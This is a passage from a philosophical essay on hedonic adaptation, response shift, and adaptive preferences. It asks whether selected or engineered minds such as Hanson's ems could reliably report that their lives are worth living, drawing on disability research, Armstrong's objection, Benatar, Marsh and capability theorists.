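The paralysed accident victims in Brickman and his colleagues' study were clearly less happy than the comparison group, though they rated their happiness above the middle of the scale. People often cite the study as showing that paralysed people end up as happy as everyone else. The researchers interviewed each person only once, so they couldn't measure recovery. The accident victims rated their past happiness at 4.41, much higher than the comparison group's 3.32, probably because their old lives looked better in hindsight.

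To measure whether life satisfaction recovers after a disability, researchers have to question the same people before and after it begins. *Long-Term Disability Is Associated With Lasting Changes in Subjective Well-Being* (Lucas, 2007) does this with two large surveys that return to the same households every year. The surveys included 679 people in Germany and 272 in Britain who became disabled while taking part, and followed them for an average of about seven and five years afterwards, respectively. Their life satisfaction fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations, depending on the survey and the severity of the disability, and recovered very little. Someone who started in the middle of the population would end up below about two-thirds of people after a fall of 0.40, and below about nine-tenths after a fall of 1.27.

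*Does Happiness Adapt?* (Oswald and Powdthavee, 2008) used British data and found more recovery. It estimated that people regained about half of the loss after a moderate disability and about 30% after a severe one, so neither analysis found that people recovered fully.

*Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (Riis et al., 2005) measured moods instead and found a much more hopeful result. Over a week, 49 dialysis patients and 49 matched healthy people used handheld computers to report repeatedly how they felt at that moment. The patients' moods weren't detectably worse. Healthy people who tried to imagine life on dialysis expected to feel far worse than the patients did. With 49 pairs, the study could have missed a small difference, and it doesn't include patients who were too ill to take part. Still, it suggests that moods, which matter more to a hedonist, may recover better than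 people's verdicts on their lives.

The prospect of escape also seems to affect adaptation. *Happily Hopeless* (Smith et al., 2009) followed patients after a bowel operation that left them with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which waste passes into a bag. Surgeons could later reverse the operation for some patients but not others. Over the next six months, the patients with permanent colostomies became more satisfied with their lives, while those waiting for a reversal did not, although their prospects were better. The groups also differed in their illnesses, so hope may not be the whole explanation. If hope does play a part, workers who know they can never leave the hall may get used to it faster than workers who think they might leave.

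But people don't get used to everything. For *Community Noise Problems* (1982), Weinstein interviewed residents four months after a new highway opened near their homes, and again a year later. They were about as annoyed by the noise the second time, and more pessimistic about ever getting used to it. Noise may be hard to adapt to because it keeps interrupting whatever a person is trying to do. If so, the loud machines could still be bothering the workers after many years.

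### Locked-in patients

Locked-in syndrome is closer to what most of us would call a terrible condition. Brain damage leaves people conscious but almost completely paralysed, and many can communicate only by moving their eyes. Bruno and colleagues (2011) asked members of a French patients' association to rate their well-being on a scale from −5, as bad as the worst period of their lives, to +5, as good as the best. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* reports that 72% of the 65 people in the analysis said they were happy, and 82% were satisfied with their personal relationships.

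Many eligible people are missing from these figures. Bruno and her colleagues invited 168 members, of whom 91 replied, and 26 of those left out the information about quality of life. Of the remaining 65, 47 were happy. The share of all 168 who were happy could therefore be anywhere from 28%, if everyone missing was unhappy, to 89%, if everyone missing was happy. The high end seems less likely, since people who are depressed or very ill may be less willing or able to spend hours answering a questionnaire with their eyes.

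The patients' other answers are mixed. Only 21% spent most of the day on activities they thought important, and 40% were dissatisfied with their part in social life. If their hearts stopped, 58% would not want doctors to resuscitate them, but only 7% wanted euthanasia. These answers are consistent because someone can be happy enough to go on living and still not want to be resuscitated.

A follow-up of 39 patients with locked-in syndrome found that nearly three-quarters reported a stable or better quality of life six years later. The severity of their physical handicap at the start didn't predict how they felt at the end. However, a follow-up can only include people who are still alive and willing to answer. *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome* (Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama, 2023), a review of the research, found that patients tend to have a better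 quality of life than their carers and relatives assume. This supports the complaint that outsiders project their own horror onto lives unlike their own.

Outsiders can also miss suffering. In the *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome*, 25 of 51 patients reported pain, which affected their sleep, thinking and quality of life. Most of them had not told the clinical staff. Eighteen were receiving treatment and described its effect as moderate. Patients with locked-in syndrome are known for adapting remarkably well, but it would have been a mistake to infer from their silence that they weren't in pain.

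### Feeling better and using the scale differently

A worker rates her well-being at 7 out of 10 before she enters the hall, at 3 in her first month, and at 6 a year later. She may feel almost as good as before. But she may also have changed what she means by 6. Researchers who study patients' quality of life call this response shift. Sprangers and Schwartz, who developed the standard account in 1999, distinguish three changes:

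- Her standards may change. She used to compare a day with the best days of her old life, and now compares it with other days in the hall.
- Her priorities may change. Music used to matter most to her, and now her friendships do.
- Her idea of well-being may change. It used to mean enjoying herself, and now means getting through the day without breaking down.

If only her standards have changed, her distress may be just as bad as it was in her first month. A change in priorities is harder to classify. If she now cares more about friendships and has good ones, her life may have improved, at least on a desire theory, and a questionnaire that ignored the change would miss any such improvement. We would also have to decide whether to trust priorities that hardship has shaped.

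How well off people seem can depend on what a survey asks. Carol Graham's *Happiness Around the World* (2009) describes a survey in Afghanistan in which people reported being somewhat happier than the world average. But when asked to compare their lives with the best possible life they could imagine, they scored below the average. One explanation is that they had adapted their feelings and everyday expectations to poverty and war, though they knew well that other people live better. Another is that "happy" meant something less demanding to them. We can't tell from the answers alone which explanation is right.

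Researchers have tried to correct for response shift. They can ask the worker at the end of the year to rate her first month again. If she now says it was a 1, she has probably changed how she uses the scale. But she might be misremembering, as Brickman's accident victims may have done when they rated their past happiness. Asking people how they feel at the moment, as Riis and his colleagues did, avoids relying on memory, but people's standards can still change. Bruno's scale uses the best and worst times in a patient's own life as its ends, which makes them more definite, but the patient still has to remember those times.

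None of these scales marks the zero point either, where life stops being good for someone. The accident victims' 2.96 was above the middle of Brickman's scale, but we don't know that the middle is the zero point.

### Minds outside the human range

Ems would be copies of human minds, so they would probably start with our ability to adapt and its limits. People recover substantially but not completely, and more from some hardships than from others. Suppose a worker's days are at +5 before she enters the hall and at −10 in her first month. If she regained half the loss, as Oswald and Powdthavee estimated for moderate disabilities, she would reach −2.5. If she regained 30%, she would reach −5.5. She would have to regain more than two-thirds to get above zero. We can't infer the real fraction in a machine hall from disability surveys, but a worker could adapt a great deal and still have bad days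 on the whole.

The human evidence also comes from people who had help. Most of the locked-in patients had satisfying relationships, and dialysis patients have doctors. An em who works alone with no one to rely on may not recover as well. But an employer could copy the people who recover best, so the average em could recover better than the average patient.

Human recovery rates are very weak evidence about minds that engineers build from scratch. Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient*, considers computer hardware designed only to produce as much pleasure ("hedonium") or as much pain ("dolorium") as possible per unit of energy. By default, he expects the two to be equally efficient. Pleasure and pain seem to make similar demands on memory, reflection and decision-making, and the evolutionary reasons for unequal amounts of them don't apply to a mind that doesn't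 have to reproduce.

One commenter objected that severe pain is easy to cause by stimulating nerves, while intense pleasure is hard to cause, and that far more physical states are deadly than healthy. Shulman replied that evolution connected pain to damage because damage is easy to detect, and that a designer wouldn't have to copy this. He seems right about that connection, but his reply doesn't establish that the best possible pleasure is as intense as the worst possible pain. The Center for Reducing Suffering doubts that it is. If our main motive is to be rid of needs and discomforts, there may be nothing better than being perfectly content. Knutsson, who replied to Shulman in 2017, does accept that engineers could produce beings with more intense pleasures and pains than ours.

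Equal efficiency also wouldn't mean equal amounts of pleasure and pain. Shulman thinks even weak benevolence could make pleasure more common. Another commenter pointed out that if powerful groups want to produce pleasure, their rivals can threaten to produce pain, so the two might increase together. The same commenter expected ordinary competition to leave little room for either, because minds that use their resources for feeling would lose out to minds that use them to reproduce.

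In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) discuss two ways designers could change what a mind feels. They could change how much time it spends at each level of pleasure or pain within the human range, for instance by weakening the boredom and tolerance that make our pleasures fade. They could also extend the range. A few moments in a fire can prevent an animal from ever having more offspring, whereas no single meal or mating adds nearly as much to its reproduction, so evolution may have favored making our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures. An engineered mind could have pleasures as strong as the worst torments. Shulman and Bostrom note that misery outside the human range might be possible too. A designer who can stop pleasure from fading could presumably do the same to pain, and then the mind wouldn't adapt at all.

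The most hopeful design is a mind that never suffers because even its worst feelings are good. The philosopher David Pearce has proposed minds that run on "gradients of bliss", in which a drop from great to mild happiness would serve the function of pain. This fits Rayo and Becker's model, in which a forager whose feelings range from +1 to +10 chooses as well as one whose feelings range from −10 to +2. Ng's model suggests that evolution wouldn't have produced such a mind because avoiding all punishment takes more energy, but a designer with plenty of energy might accept that. Reducing Suffering's *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness* expresses uncertainty about whether gradients of bliss could work, and doubt that our robot descendants would care enough about suffering to use them. An employer in the hall would have little reason to pay for them unless happy workers got more done.

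## Adapted minds that say their lives are worth living

Theories of selection and studies of patients leave it uncertain how much the workers in the machine hall would suffer. We could also ask them. Hanson's case for a future full of ems depends heavily on what they would answer. He has made that case in his 1994 article, in *The Age of Em*, in posts about poor lives and low needs on his blog Overcoming Bias, and in an online exchange with Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who works on the risks of AI. He doesn't set it out in numbered steps, but it comes to something like this:

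1. Competition will produce an enormous number of ems living near subsistence.
2. Those ems will value their lives.
3. If someone values her life, it is worth living.
4. Adding lives that are worth living makes the world better.

So a world with the ems is better than the same world without them.

Whether adding such lives improves the world depends on how we add up the value of lives, and a critical-level utilitarian may deny that it does. A commenter at Overcoming Bias defended the idea by arguing that if a billion barely worthwhile lives weren't better than 10,000 very rich ones, the rich would be justified in wiping out a continent to save themselves. But killing a billion existing people is wrong for reasons that don't apply to never creating them. Most of the dispute between Hanson and his critics is about step 3.

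### Why ems on low wages would want to live

Hanson imagines an em who works as a contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, and she doesn't care whether there are more people like her. She agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living, which depends on whether a lawyer's wages would cover some minimum standard of living. She might agree even if the copy had to start in debt for its hardware. As long as lawyers earn more than her minimum, she keeps agreeing, and every new copy pushes wages down. Wages end up near the lowest that any capable em lawyer will accept, and a large share of all lawyers are copies of the em who accepts that wage.

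Hanson admits that few productive people today would work at subsistence level. He expects selection to produce people who would, because the ems who keep making copies as wages fall will be those who value life even when it is hard. Lenders would speed this up by seeking candidates with "the most extreme and pliable values", since they are the most likely to repay their loans. He mentions that someone could also try to change an em's values with the equivalent of drugs, or with torture, and try again from the same starting point. He doesn't advocate this, and suspects that human values already vary enough to make it unnecessary.

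He doesn't expect ems to become as poor as possible. Selection would favour whatever earns an em and her copies the most in the long run, so ems would lose only the "frills" that don't pay for themselves. They would keep an hour of rest, for example, if it improved their work enough to make up for the lost earnings.

The forecast could be wrong. *Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, an online list of ways humanity might avoid living near subsistence, starts with six and warns against treating any far-future outcome as inevitable. But we can still ask how good the ems' lives would be if Hanson is right about the economics.

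The decision to make copies tells us little about whether the copies' lives are worth living. Hanson says that falling wealth per copy wouldn't be bad from the ems' point of view, because their choice would show that they prefer many poorer copies to one richer one, much as parents accept the expense of having children. But parents' choice to have children in poverty shows what the parents prefer, not how the children's lives go. One commenter in *Superintelligence 18* expected some people to agree to copying with no assurances about what happens to the copy. Egoists who don't identify with their copies are the obvious example. Selection would also favour such people, so we need to know what the copies themselves think.

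### The lives of our ancestors

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson points out that almost all animals, almost all humans until a few hundred years ago, and a billion people today have in effect lived on subsistence wages. This is his answer to people who doubt that life at subsistence can be worth living. The economist Bryan Caplan quotes the passage in a critique for Econlib (2016).

Hanson put the point to Armstrong more personally. He said Armstrong seemed to think that the typical human or animal life in history was not worth living, and so to prefer that those humans and animals had never existed. If so, Hanson said, Armstrong must see people like himself as rare exceptions, and may wonder whether his own existence justifies all the suffering that led to it.

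Armstrong answered that he would prefer those lives to have been better, not more numerous. He also denied that he wanted a future full of people like himself. He would gladly accept a world without mathematicians, men or any copy of him if that would avoid a world full of death in which individuals have little choice. He thereby answers the charge of self-centredness, but he doesn't say whether he thinks the typical past life was worth living.

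Caplan imagines a middle-class American parent whose child is destined to earn a subsistence wage. Hearing that nearly every animal has had the same fate would only make the parent feel worse. That seems right, but Hanson can reply that he is asking for consistency, comforting or not, and that if a life at some level of welfare was worth living in 1600, a life at the same level will be worth living in 2600.

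Someone could also be consistent by concluding that most animals and a great many humans have had bad lives, as Ng does about animals that die young. That conclusion is grim, but its grimness isn't evidence that it's false.

People sometimes resist this claim by asking whether our ancestors should not have made our lives possible. *The (Newest) Population Problem*, published by Genealogies of Modernity, quotes the journalist Ezra Klein asking roughly this question. The question combines two issues, whether a life is good for the person living it and whether it is worth it for the sake of others. A peasant's life could have been bad for her and still have been worth it for the sake of the people who came later. We can't say the same of a future of suffering unless something better follows it.

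The historical argument also assumes that em poverty would be about as bad as ancient poverty. Hanson thinks it would be less bad, since ems needn't suffer hunger, exhaustion, pain or sickness. Caplan thinks Hanson greatly overstates the quality of their lives. If Hanson is right, the comparison with our ancestors supports him, but only if those ancestors had good lives.

*No, human life was not a misery until the 1950s* argues that past lives were often worth living, because joy and contentment are worth the same to the person who feels them whatever else is happening in the world. But to find out how much joy there was, we usually rely on what people said about their lives and on the fact that they went on living. Hanson offers the same kind of evidence about ems.

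### Wanting to live and enjoying life

Armstrong's main objection is that selection among copies favours ems who want to live, whether or not they enjoy living. Suppose two ems do equally good work. One enjoys her days but would agree to be copied only if the copy could afford a few comforts. The other is miserable but so attached to life that she would agree to be copied on any terms. When wages fall too low to pay for the comforts, only the miserable em keeps making copies. If her line doubles ten times, there are 1,024 of her, all saying that they want to live, and still only one contented em.

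Many of these ems won't live long. Wages near subsistence leave them no savings, so an em who earns too little one month may be unable to pay for her hardware. If one in ten couldn't pay each month, fewer than a third would last a year. Copies of the survivors would replace those who died, so the population could stay the same size while most of its members died wanting to live. Armstrong called this "mass death of unhappy life-loving uploads".

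Wanting and enjoying can occur separately in real brains. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes "wanting", an animal's motivation to get a reward, from "liking", the pleasure it gets from having the reward. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter, as human babies do, so researchers can measure liking separately from how much a rat eats. Rats that have lost nearly all the dopamine in their brains will starve unless someone feeds them, but they still lick their lips at sugar. Electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus can make rats eat much more without any sign that they like the food more.

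These experiments give us reason to doubt that a strong want must come from pleasure. But they concern wanting particular rewards, which is simpler than a worker's considered wish to go on living, so they don't show that anyone could want to live while getting nothing from life.

Hanson himself accepts that wanting differs from happiness. A post at Econlib quotes him saying that we know wanting as "a different feeling from happiness". His examples include people who expect to choose money over sleep, friends or a shorter commute, even though they expect to be less happy as a result. He could conclude that happiness isn't all that matters to people. Desire theorists would accept that conclusion but hedonists would reject it, so whether a life must be worth living if the person living it values it depends partly on which theory of welfare is right.

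### Hanson's answers

Hanson answers the point about mass death by questioning what death would mean to an em. He told Armstrong that nearly any competitive world contains a lot of death if death is defined broadly enough, but that this doesn't mean individuals will often feel terror at the prospect. That depends on their psychology and how they think about death. In 1994 Hanson expected ems to evolve a relaxed attitude to the end of a recent copy. Some people would think it not much worse than being too drunk to remember a party, since they would lose only what had happened since the copy split off. This argument helps with short-lived copies whose originals survive, but much less with an em who has lived separately for thirty years.

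He also expects ems to remain recognisably human. He tells Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality* that ems inherit their desires from "the spaghetti code that evolution gave humans", and would have mostly the same range of desires as we do. If so, wanting to live should be about as closely linked to enjoying life in ems as it is in us, unless selection weakens the link.

How much selection weakens this testimony depends on how unusual the selected people are. A participant in *Superintelligence 18* pointed out that if a large fraction of people would already be willing to create copies on low wages, it would take very little selection to find them. If half of us are willing, selecting for willingness doesn't pick unusual people. But Hanson told Horgan that most ems would descend from a few hundred humans. That is roughly one in 20 million of the eight billion people alive, so they could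 be very unusual. Hanson expects them to be selected for productivity, so it matters a great deal whether happy people are more productive.

There are some reasons to hope that the lives of emulated brains, or "ems", are worth living. Making miserable workers a little happier doesn't seem to make them less productive today, and ems could test something like an antidepressant quickly by trying it on copies. Distress at having too little computing power may also be less deeply rooted than distress at having too little food. But the people who run ems may not understand emulated brains well enough to adjust them.

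Hanson says he is mainly trying to predict what will happen if nobody regulates ems much, and that people who dislike the result can use his work to look for better policies. But when someone pressed him to compare the em world with life now, he said it would add trillions of ems with lives worth living to the billions of humans who would exist anyway, and that this sounded good to him. Whether he is right depends largely on whether we can believe the ems when they say their lives are worth living.

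### What the workers' answers are worth

Suppose 100 workers have good lives and 100 have bad ones, and that 90 of the first group and 20 of the second say their lives are worth living. Of the 110 who say this, 90 have good lives, so hearing it from a worker raises the chance that her life is good from 50% to about 82%.

Now suppose selection has changed how workers answer, so that 99% of those with good lives and 95% of those with bad lives say yes. Out of 100 workers with good lives and 100 with bad lives, 194 would say yes, and only 99 of those have good lives. A yes now raises the chance that a worker's life is good from 50% to about 51%.

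| | Good lives called worth living | Bad lives called worth living | Chance of a good life after a yes | Chance of a good life after a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little selection | 90% | 20% | 82% | 11% |
| Strong selection | 99% | 95% | 51% | 17% |

The percentages are invented, but they show why Armstrong's objection is so damaging if he is right about selection. The workers would almost certainly say yes whether or not their lives were worth living, so their answer is nearly worthless as evidence, even if they are not lying or confused.

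It doesn't follow that their lives are bad. Because their yes is uninformative, the odds that their lives are good stay about even, and someone who started with better odds can keep them. If employers mostly copied happy workers because they got more done, 80% of the workers might have good lives before we asked them anything, and a yes would raise this only to 81%. Hanson would then be right about most of these lives, but the evidence would come from employers' incentive to copy happy workers.

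Complaints stay informative even under strong selection. Only six of the 200 workers then say their lives are not worth living, and five of those six have bad lives. An employer would be making a serious mistake by dismissing a rare complaint because everyone else seems satisfied.

Asking more workers wouldn't help much. With the strong-selection figures, 97% would say yes if half the lives were good, and 98% would say yes if three-quarters were. So an error of one percentage point in our estimate of how readily workers say yes could change our estimate of the share of good lives by 25 points. The answers also wouldn't be fully independent, because the trillion workers descend from a few hundred people.

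### Staying alive as evidence

People who distrust what others say about their own lives often look at behaviour instead. Most people, including most very poor people, don't kill themselves, so it seems they must find their lives worth living. Economists call this kind of evidence revealed preference, because we infer what people prefer from what they choose.

One participant in the debate between Hanson and Armstrong gave a good example of why people can want to stay alive without judging their lives worth living. A middle-aged translator with dull work, a kind husband and a cat couldn't tell whether the good in 56 years of life had outweighed the bad. If someone proposed creating another person to live the same life, the translator would ask why anyone would want to. But the translator wasn't ready to die, because there was a holiday to look forward to and dying would probably be very unpleasant.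 Another participant knew several people who didn't think their lives were worth living but stayed alive to make the world better.

We can put this as a rough formula. Let r be what the rest of someone's life is worth to her, f the strength of her fear of dying, and d the strength of her sense of duty to other people. If she could choose, she would stay alive whenever

r + f + d > 0

If f is 20 and d is 15, she would stay alive even if r were −30. Her choice shows only that r is above −35. It also concerns the rest of her life, so even if her life is worth continuing, it may not have been worth starting.

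Fear can explain other behaviour too. *No, human life was not a misery until the 1950s* mentions the author's uncle, who said repeatedly that he didn't want to live any more but carefully avoided Covid. The post treats his caution as a sign that he valued being alive. Perhaps he did, but he may only have wanted to avoid dying of Covid.

The formula also assumes that people can choose. Animals make up most of the beings in Hanson's historical argument, but they presumably can't form the idea of suicide, so the absence of suicide among them is no evidence of whether their lives are good. People in captivity or with very severe disabilities may lack the means. An em's employer could control her hardware and, if she ended her life in the afternoon, restart her from a backup made that morning. Employers would also avoid copying anyone who seemed likely to give up. The suicide rate in the hall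 could therefore be close to zero regardless of how the workers felt.

### Benatar, Marsh and our own lives

Natural selection has also shaped what ordinary people think of their lives. Ancestors who thought life was worth living and passing on would tend to leave more descendants than those who didn't. If this kind of selection discredits the workers' answers, it may discredit ours as well.

Benatar accepts something close to this. Besides his asymmetry between pain and pleasure, he argues that human lives are much worse than we think. *Quality of Life Assessments, Cognitive Reliability, and Procreative Responsibility* (Marsh, 2014) sets out this argument and adds to it. We get used to bad conditions and stop noticing how bad they are. We remember good events more readily than bad ones, and we judge our lives by comparing them with other people's. Living to a hundred seems wonderful only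 because most people die sooner. We also overlook small discomforts, such as boredom, itches, and being too hot or too cold, although they take up thousands of hours. Benatar concludes that all human lives are bad, even those that people describe cheerfully.

Marsh thinks the conclusion goes too far. People adapt to good things as well as bad ones, so they may underrate their pleasures as much as their pains. Benatar replies that we start from a level that is already too optimistic. Marsh answers that even if we would believe our lives were good whether or not they were, this wouldn't show that they are bad. People inside a perfect computer simulation would believe they weren't in one, but we can't infer from this that we are in one. Our belief would be poor evidence either way, much like a yes from a strongly selected worker.

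Marsh also thinks Benatar lists life's evils at length and says little about its goods. Benatar observes that billions of people want to be younger, richer and better looking, and never will be. Marsh writes a cheerful version of the same passage, in which billions of people want to talk to their friends, hear music and eat good meals, and do. He claims only that both versions are suspiciously easy to write, not that the cheerful one is correct.

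Marsh draws a more cautious conclusion. He argues that either we can't judge many human lives well enough to know how good they are, or we can and they turn out to be very mixed. In either case, many parents may not meet the philosopher Jeff McMahan's standard, under which having a child is normally permissible if one can reasonably expect the good in the child's life to significantly outweigh the bad. Marsh thinks this possibility should be taken seriously, but he doesn't claim that it is true.

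Some of his evidence for adaptation is weaker than he suggests. He says that most terrible events stop affecting people emotionally after about three months, and that paraplegics are often happy again after a year. But in Lucas's household surveys, people who became disabled remained much less satisfied for years. This suggests that people's judgments of their lives do respond to what happens to them. For people not selected by an employer, something like the 90% and 20% figures may be more accurate than 99% and 95%.

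Marsh also cites evidence from Haybron that doesn't depend on how quickly people adapt. Haybron describes a study that sampled people's emotions at random moments and found negative ones more than a third of the time. He also argues that we can be wrong about our present moods, because a background anxiety is easy to miss. He is more sceptical on this point than Benatar, who thinks nobody can be mistaken about whether their present state is positive or negative.

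Marsh's best reason for optimism is the value of relationships. When someone we love dies, we rarely wish we had never known them, and he doubts that simple biases explain this. The worker who spends two hours each evening with friends would have such relationships, but an em who starts work alone and stops when the task is done might not.

Marsh also considers the reply that it hardly matters if happy people are deceived, since most of us would choose a comforting illusion over misery. He answers that an illusion may be better than misery for someone who already exists, but this doesn't justify creating beings who can be happy only if they are radically deceived. Similarly, if the workers in the hell future could bear the hall only by misjudging their own lives, we might decide not to correct them and still think it would have been better not to create them.

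### Does adaptation discredit both sides?

Outsiders have adapted too, but to comfort. Healthy people expected life on dialysis to feel far worse than patients found it, and someone who has never been poor may make the same mistake about poverty. A commenter at Overcoming Bias compared the outsider to a shopper who wouldn't buy something and concludes that anyone who does is being cheated. He added that how bad an experience seems to him depends heavily on what he expected, and that he will put up with much more if he knows he isn't alone in it.

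We can treat the outsider's verdict the same way as the worker's. Suppose outsiders are so horrified by the hall that they would call 95% of the good lives there bad, and 99% of the bad ones. If they call a worker's life bad, the chance that it is good then falls only from 50% to 49%. Both sides' verdicts can therefore be nearly useless as evidence, so we can't discredit the workers and then rely on our own horror.

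Outsiders go wrong mainly by imagining feelings that the workers may not have, which they can correct by learning more about the workers. The workers have the feelings themselves, but they may sum them up wrongly or be wrong to call them good. Marsh quotes the philosopher David Velleman, who thinks we should generally defer to people about whether their own lives are worth living. One of his reasons is that liking some part of your life can help make it good for you, but an outsider's dislike can't make it bad for you.

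We should usually trust locked-in patients over horrified visitors about whether the patients' lives are worth living, because nobody selected the patients for saying that they are happy. That reason doesn't apply to workers whose employer copied them because they wanted to live on any terms. For those workers, we need evidence that doesn't depend on what they were selected for.

Ems would allow experiments that we can't do on people. Researchers could choose volunteers at random and run two copies of each, one in the hall and one in ordinary comfort. They would first promise that nothing the volunteers said would affect who got copied. After a year, each pair could compare their experiences. An outsider who thought life in the hall was hell could send a copy of herself to find out. If most of the random volunteers came to like it there, their answers would be much stronger evidence than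 the answers of workers the employer had picked.

The experiment would tell us about the volunteers, though, and the selected workers might feel better or worse than the volunteers do. To check, researchers could look in the volunteers' emulated brains for patterns that go with enjoyment and not just with wanting, then look for the same patterns in the workers. An employer who selected people for saying yes would have no particular reason to alter those patterns, but might start to if a good reading were required to run more copies. The method also depends on the workers having human brains, because we might not know which patterns to look for in a mind that engineers had designed from scratch.

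## Preferences shaped by hardship or by design

Suppose researchers looked inside the workers' brains and found that they really do want the lives they have, as they say they do. On a simple desire theory, this would be strong evidence that their lives are good. But if a worker wants this life only because the hall or her employer changed her, we might doubt how much she benefits from getting it.

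Philosophers call these adaptive preferences, and have mostly discussed them to work out what a society owes to poor or oppressed people. For that purpose, they only need to show that a contented person's life could go much better. To rank a future of suffering against extinction, we need to know whether her life is good or bad for her overall, and most of the classic arguments are not about this.

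### The fox and the grapes

The philosopher Jon Elster introduced the idea of adaptive preferences with an old fable, in which a fox can't reach some grapes and so decides that they are too sour and that he never wanted them. According to *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015), Elster and his critics mostly look for the fault in how the fox formed his preference. He changed his mind without noticing, and his new opinion may not fit his other beliefs about how sweet fruit should be. If he had deliberately learned to like a sweeter fruit that grows lower down, they would call this character planning rather than an adaptive preference, even though he would still have done it because the grapes were out of reach.

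This test can distinguish between two workers who have both given up on becoming musicians. One thinks about her chances, is sad for a while, and starts singing with her friends in the evenings. The other deceives herself, as the fox does, by deciding that music was always a waste of time.

Her preference misleads us about her well-being if she would be better off giving it up *and* getting what she would then want. Suppose that, on a desire theory, longing to be a musician and failing counts as −10, not caring about music as 0, and longing to be one and succeeding as +10. If she could leave the hall, she could gain 10 by seeing through her self-deception. If she can never leave, seeing through it would only make her 10 worse off. Elster's account gives us a reason to think that she could have had a better life elsewhere, but not much reason to think that her life is worse than nothing.

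### People who expect little

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen was more concerned with people who are badly off but don't complain. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* quotes his remark that what seems possible affects "what we dare to desire and what we are pained not to get". Someone who is hungry, ill and homeless may still be fairly happy if she has learned to want only what she can get.

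Sen gives the example of a 1944 survey in India, taken after the Great Bengal Famine. Only 2.5% of widows described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 48.5% of widowers, although the widows suffered more from malnutrition. A government that relied on these answers would have treated the widowers first. Sen concludes that we shouldn't measure how well people are doing by their happiness or satisfied desires. He and other capability theorists look at what people are able to do and be, such as whether they can be well nourished.

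Martha Nussbaum, whose version of the capability approach lists central capabilities, thinks Elster was wrong to focus on how preferences form. Most of us once hoped to be the best opera singer or basketball player in the world, and it is often good that we stopped, even if we didn't notice ourselves stopping. Nussbaum thinks an adapted preference is a problem only if it is for something we shouldn't prefer. She discusses educational videos that an Indian women's organisation made to show women they had more options. If the videos had taught women to stay in the house all day, nobody would say they had corrected the women's preferences. We approve of the videos because we already think self-respect and earning a living are good.

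On Nussbaum's view, if a worker has got used to having no freedom and says she doesn't want any, her preference isn't evidence about which capabilities matter. But her wish to keep the friends she has got used to having is evidence, even though she formed it in the same way.

This makes it easy to criticise the hall, but *What are Adaptive Preferences?* points out that the method may be circular. Nussbaum hopes that people from many cultures will agree on the list. But if we count only reliable preferences, and call preferences reliable only when they favour what is on the list, everyone we count will already agree with it. Even if the method is sound, the list tells us which opportunities people should have, and a worker could lack several of them and still have a life above the zero point.

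### Sensible responses to bad conditions

Serene Khader, a philosopher who writes about poverty and women's empowerment, thinks outsiders are too quick to find something wrong with people like the widows. A widow who gives her food to her children may care more about them than about herself, or may expect them to look after her later if they grow up healthy, so her choice may be the best one available to her. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* uses this point to distinguish two kinds of unreliability. The widow's contentment may be a good guide to her own interests, given her situation, but a bad guide to how much healthcare she is entitled to.

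Khader's own account judges preferences by their connection to flourishing. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, a review of her book, quotes her definition. In slightly simpler words, an adaptive preference is one that

- is inconsistent with basic flourishing,
- formed in conditions that don't help people flourish, and
- might change, we believe, if the person examined it and experienced better conditions.

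Khader deliberately keeps her idea of flourishing vague so that people can work out the details with those they want to help. She denies that people with adaptive preferences must be irrational or lack autonomy. She also describes three mistakes outsiders make, and we could make all of them about the hall.

- We may take a choice between bad options for a preference about all options. If a worker stays because the only alternative is to be switched off, we learn how she ranks those two things and nothing about how she would rank a third.
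- We may treat flourishing as a single quantity and miss the trade-offs that people face. Khader's example is a woman who risks HIV infection to avoid angering the husband whose income and protection she depends on. She isn't indifferent to her health.
- We may mistake an unfamiliar way of flourishing for a lack of it. This is close to the complaint that we project our own reactions onto adapted minds.

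The reviewer asks why we should call a preference adaptive if the person is choosing rationally under bad conditions, since nothing is wrong with the preference itself. This objection seems right for the worker who stays only to avoid being switched off, but it doesn't apply to a worker who would still choose to stay in the hall if given a real chance to leave.

### Defending people who have adapted

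Donald Bruckner argues that many of the adaptive preferences that other philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. His test is whether the person endorses the preference after thinking about it. If she does, it gives her reasons to act, just as any other preference would. On this view, someone who aims low to avoid disappointment isn't necessarily wasting her life. Bruckner admits that it is hard to say what kind of reflection is enough. People can endorse irrational things after thinking about them, and nobody can have full information about every alternative.

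The devoted worker, who cares most about her work, would probably pass this test, but the self-deceiving worker might fail it once she noticed why she had stopped caring about music.

Calling a preference adaptive can also do harm, as Elizabeth Barnes has argued in the case of disability. *Disability and adaptive preference* (Barnes, 2009) criticises the capability approach on these grounds, and *What are Adaptive Preferences?* describes her objection. If bodily health is on the list of central capabilities, a disabled person who prefers her own life seems to prefer something worse. Capability theorists then have to take health off the list or ignore her opinion, and Barnes expects them to ignore it.

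Barnes defends the mere-difference view, which holds that being disabled is a way of being different and doesn't by itself make someone worse off. In her *Reply to Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu*, she says her critics fail to appreciate the "unique epistemic factors" in philosophical discussions of disability. One danger is that if we treat a disabled person's complaints as evidence that her life is bad, and her contentment as evidence that she has adapted to a bad life, nothing she says could count as evidence that her life is good. We should be able to point to something besides her contentment, such as untreated pain or a lack of alternatives, before we discount what she says.

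*What are Adaptive Preferences?* accepts much of this criticism but denies that capability theorists have to exclude disabled people's preferences in general. It adds that theorists can set a preference aside when deciding what people are entitled to without calling anyone irrational. Similarly, we could insist that every worker in the hall should be free to leave, even if none of them wants to, and still believe a worker who says that her life is good for her.

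Philosophers still disagree about what makes adaptive preferences a problem. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2021) cites the number of competing explanations as evidence of this. It argues against Dale Dorsey, who thinks that if something is wrong with these preferences, the explanation is something other than adaptation. Dorsey's position fits the hall quite well. When we look for what is bad in a worker's life, we usually point to her distress, her false beliefs or her lack of freedom, which would be bad whether or not she had adapted to them.

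### Before and after the change

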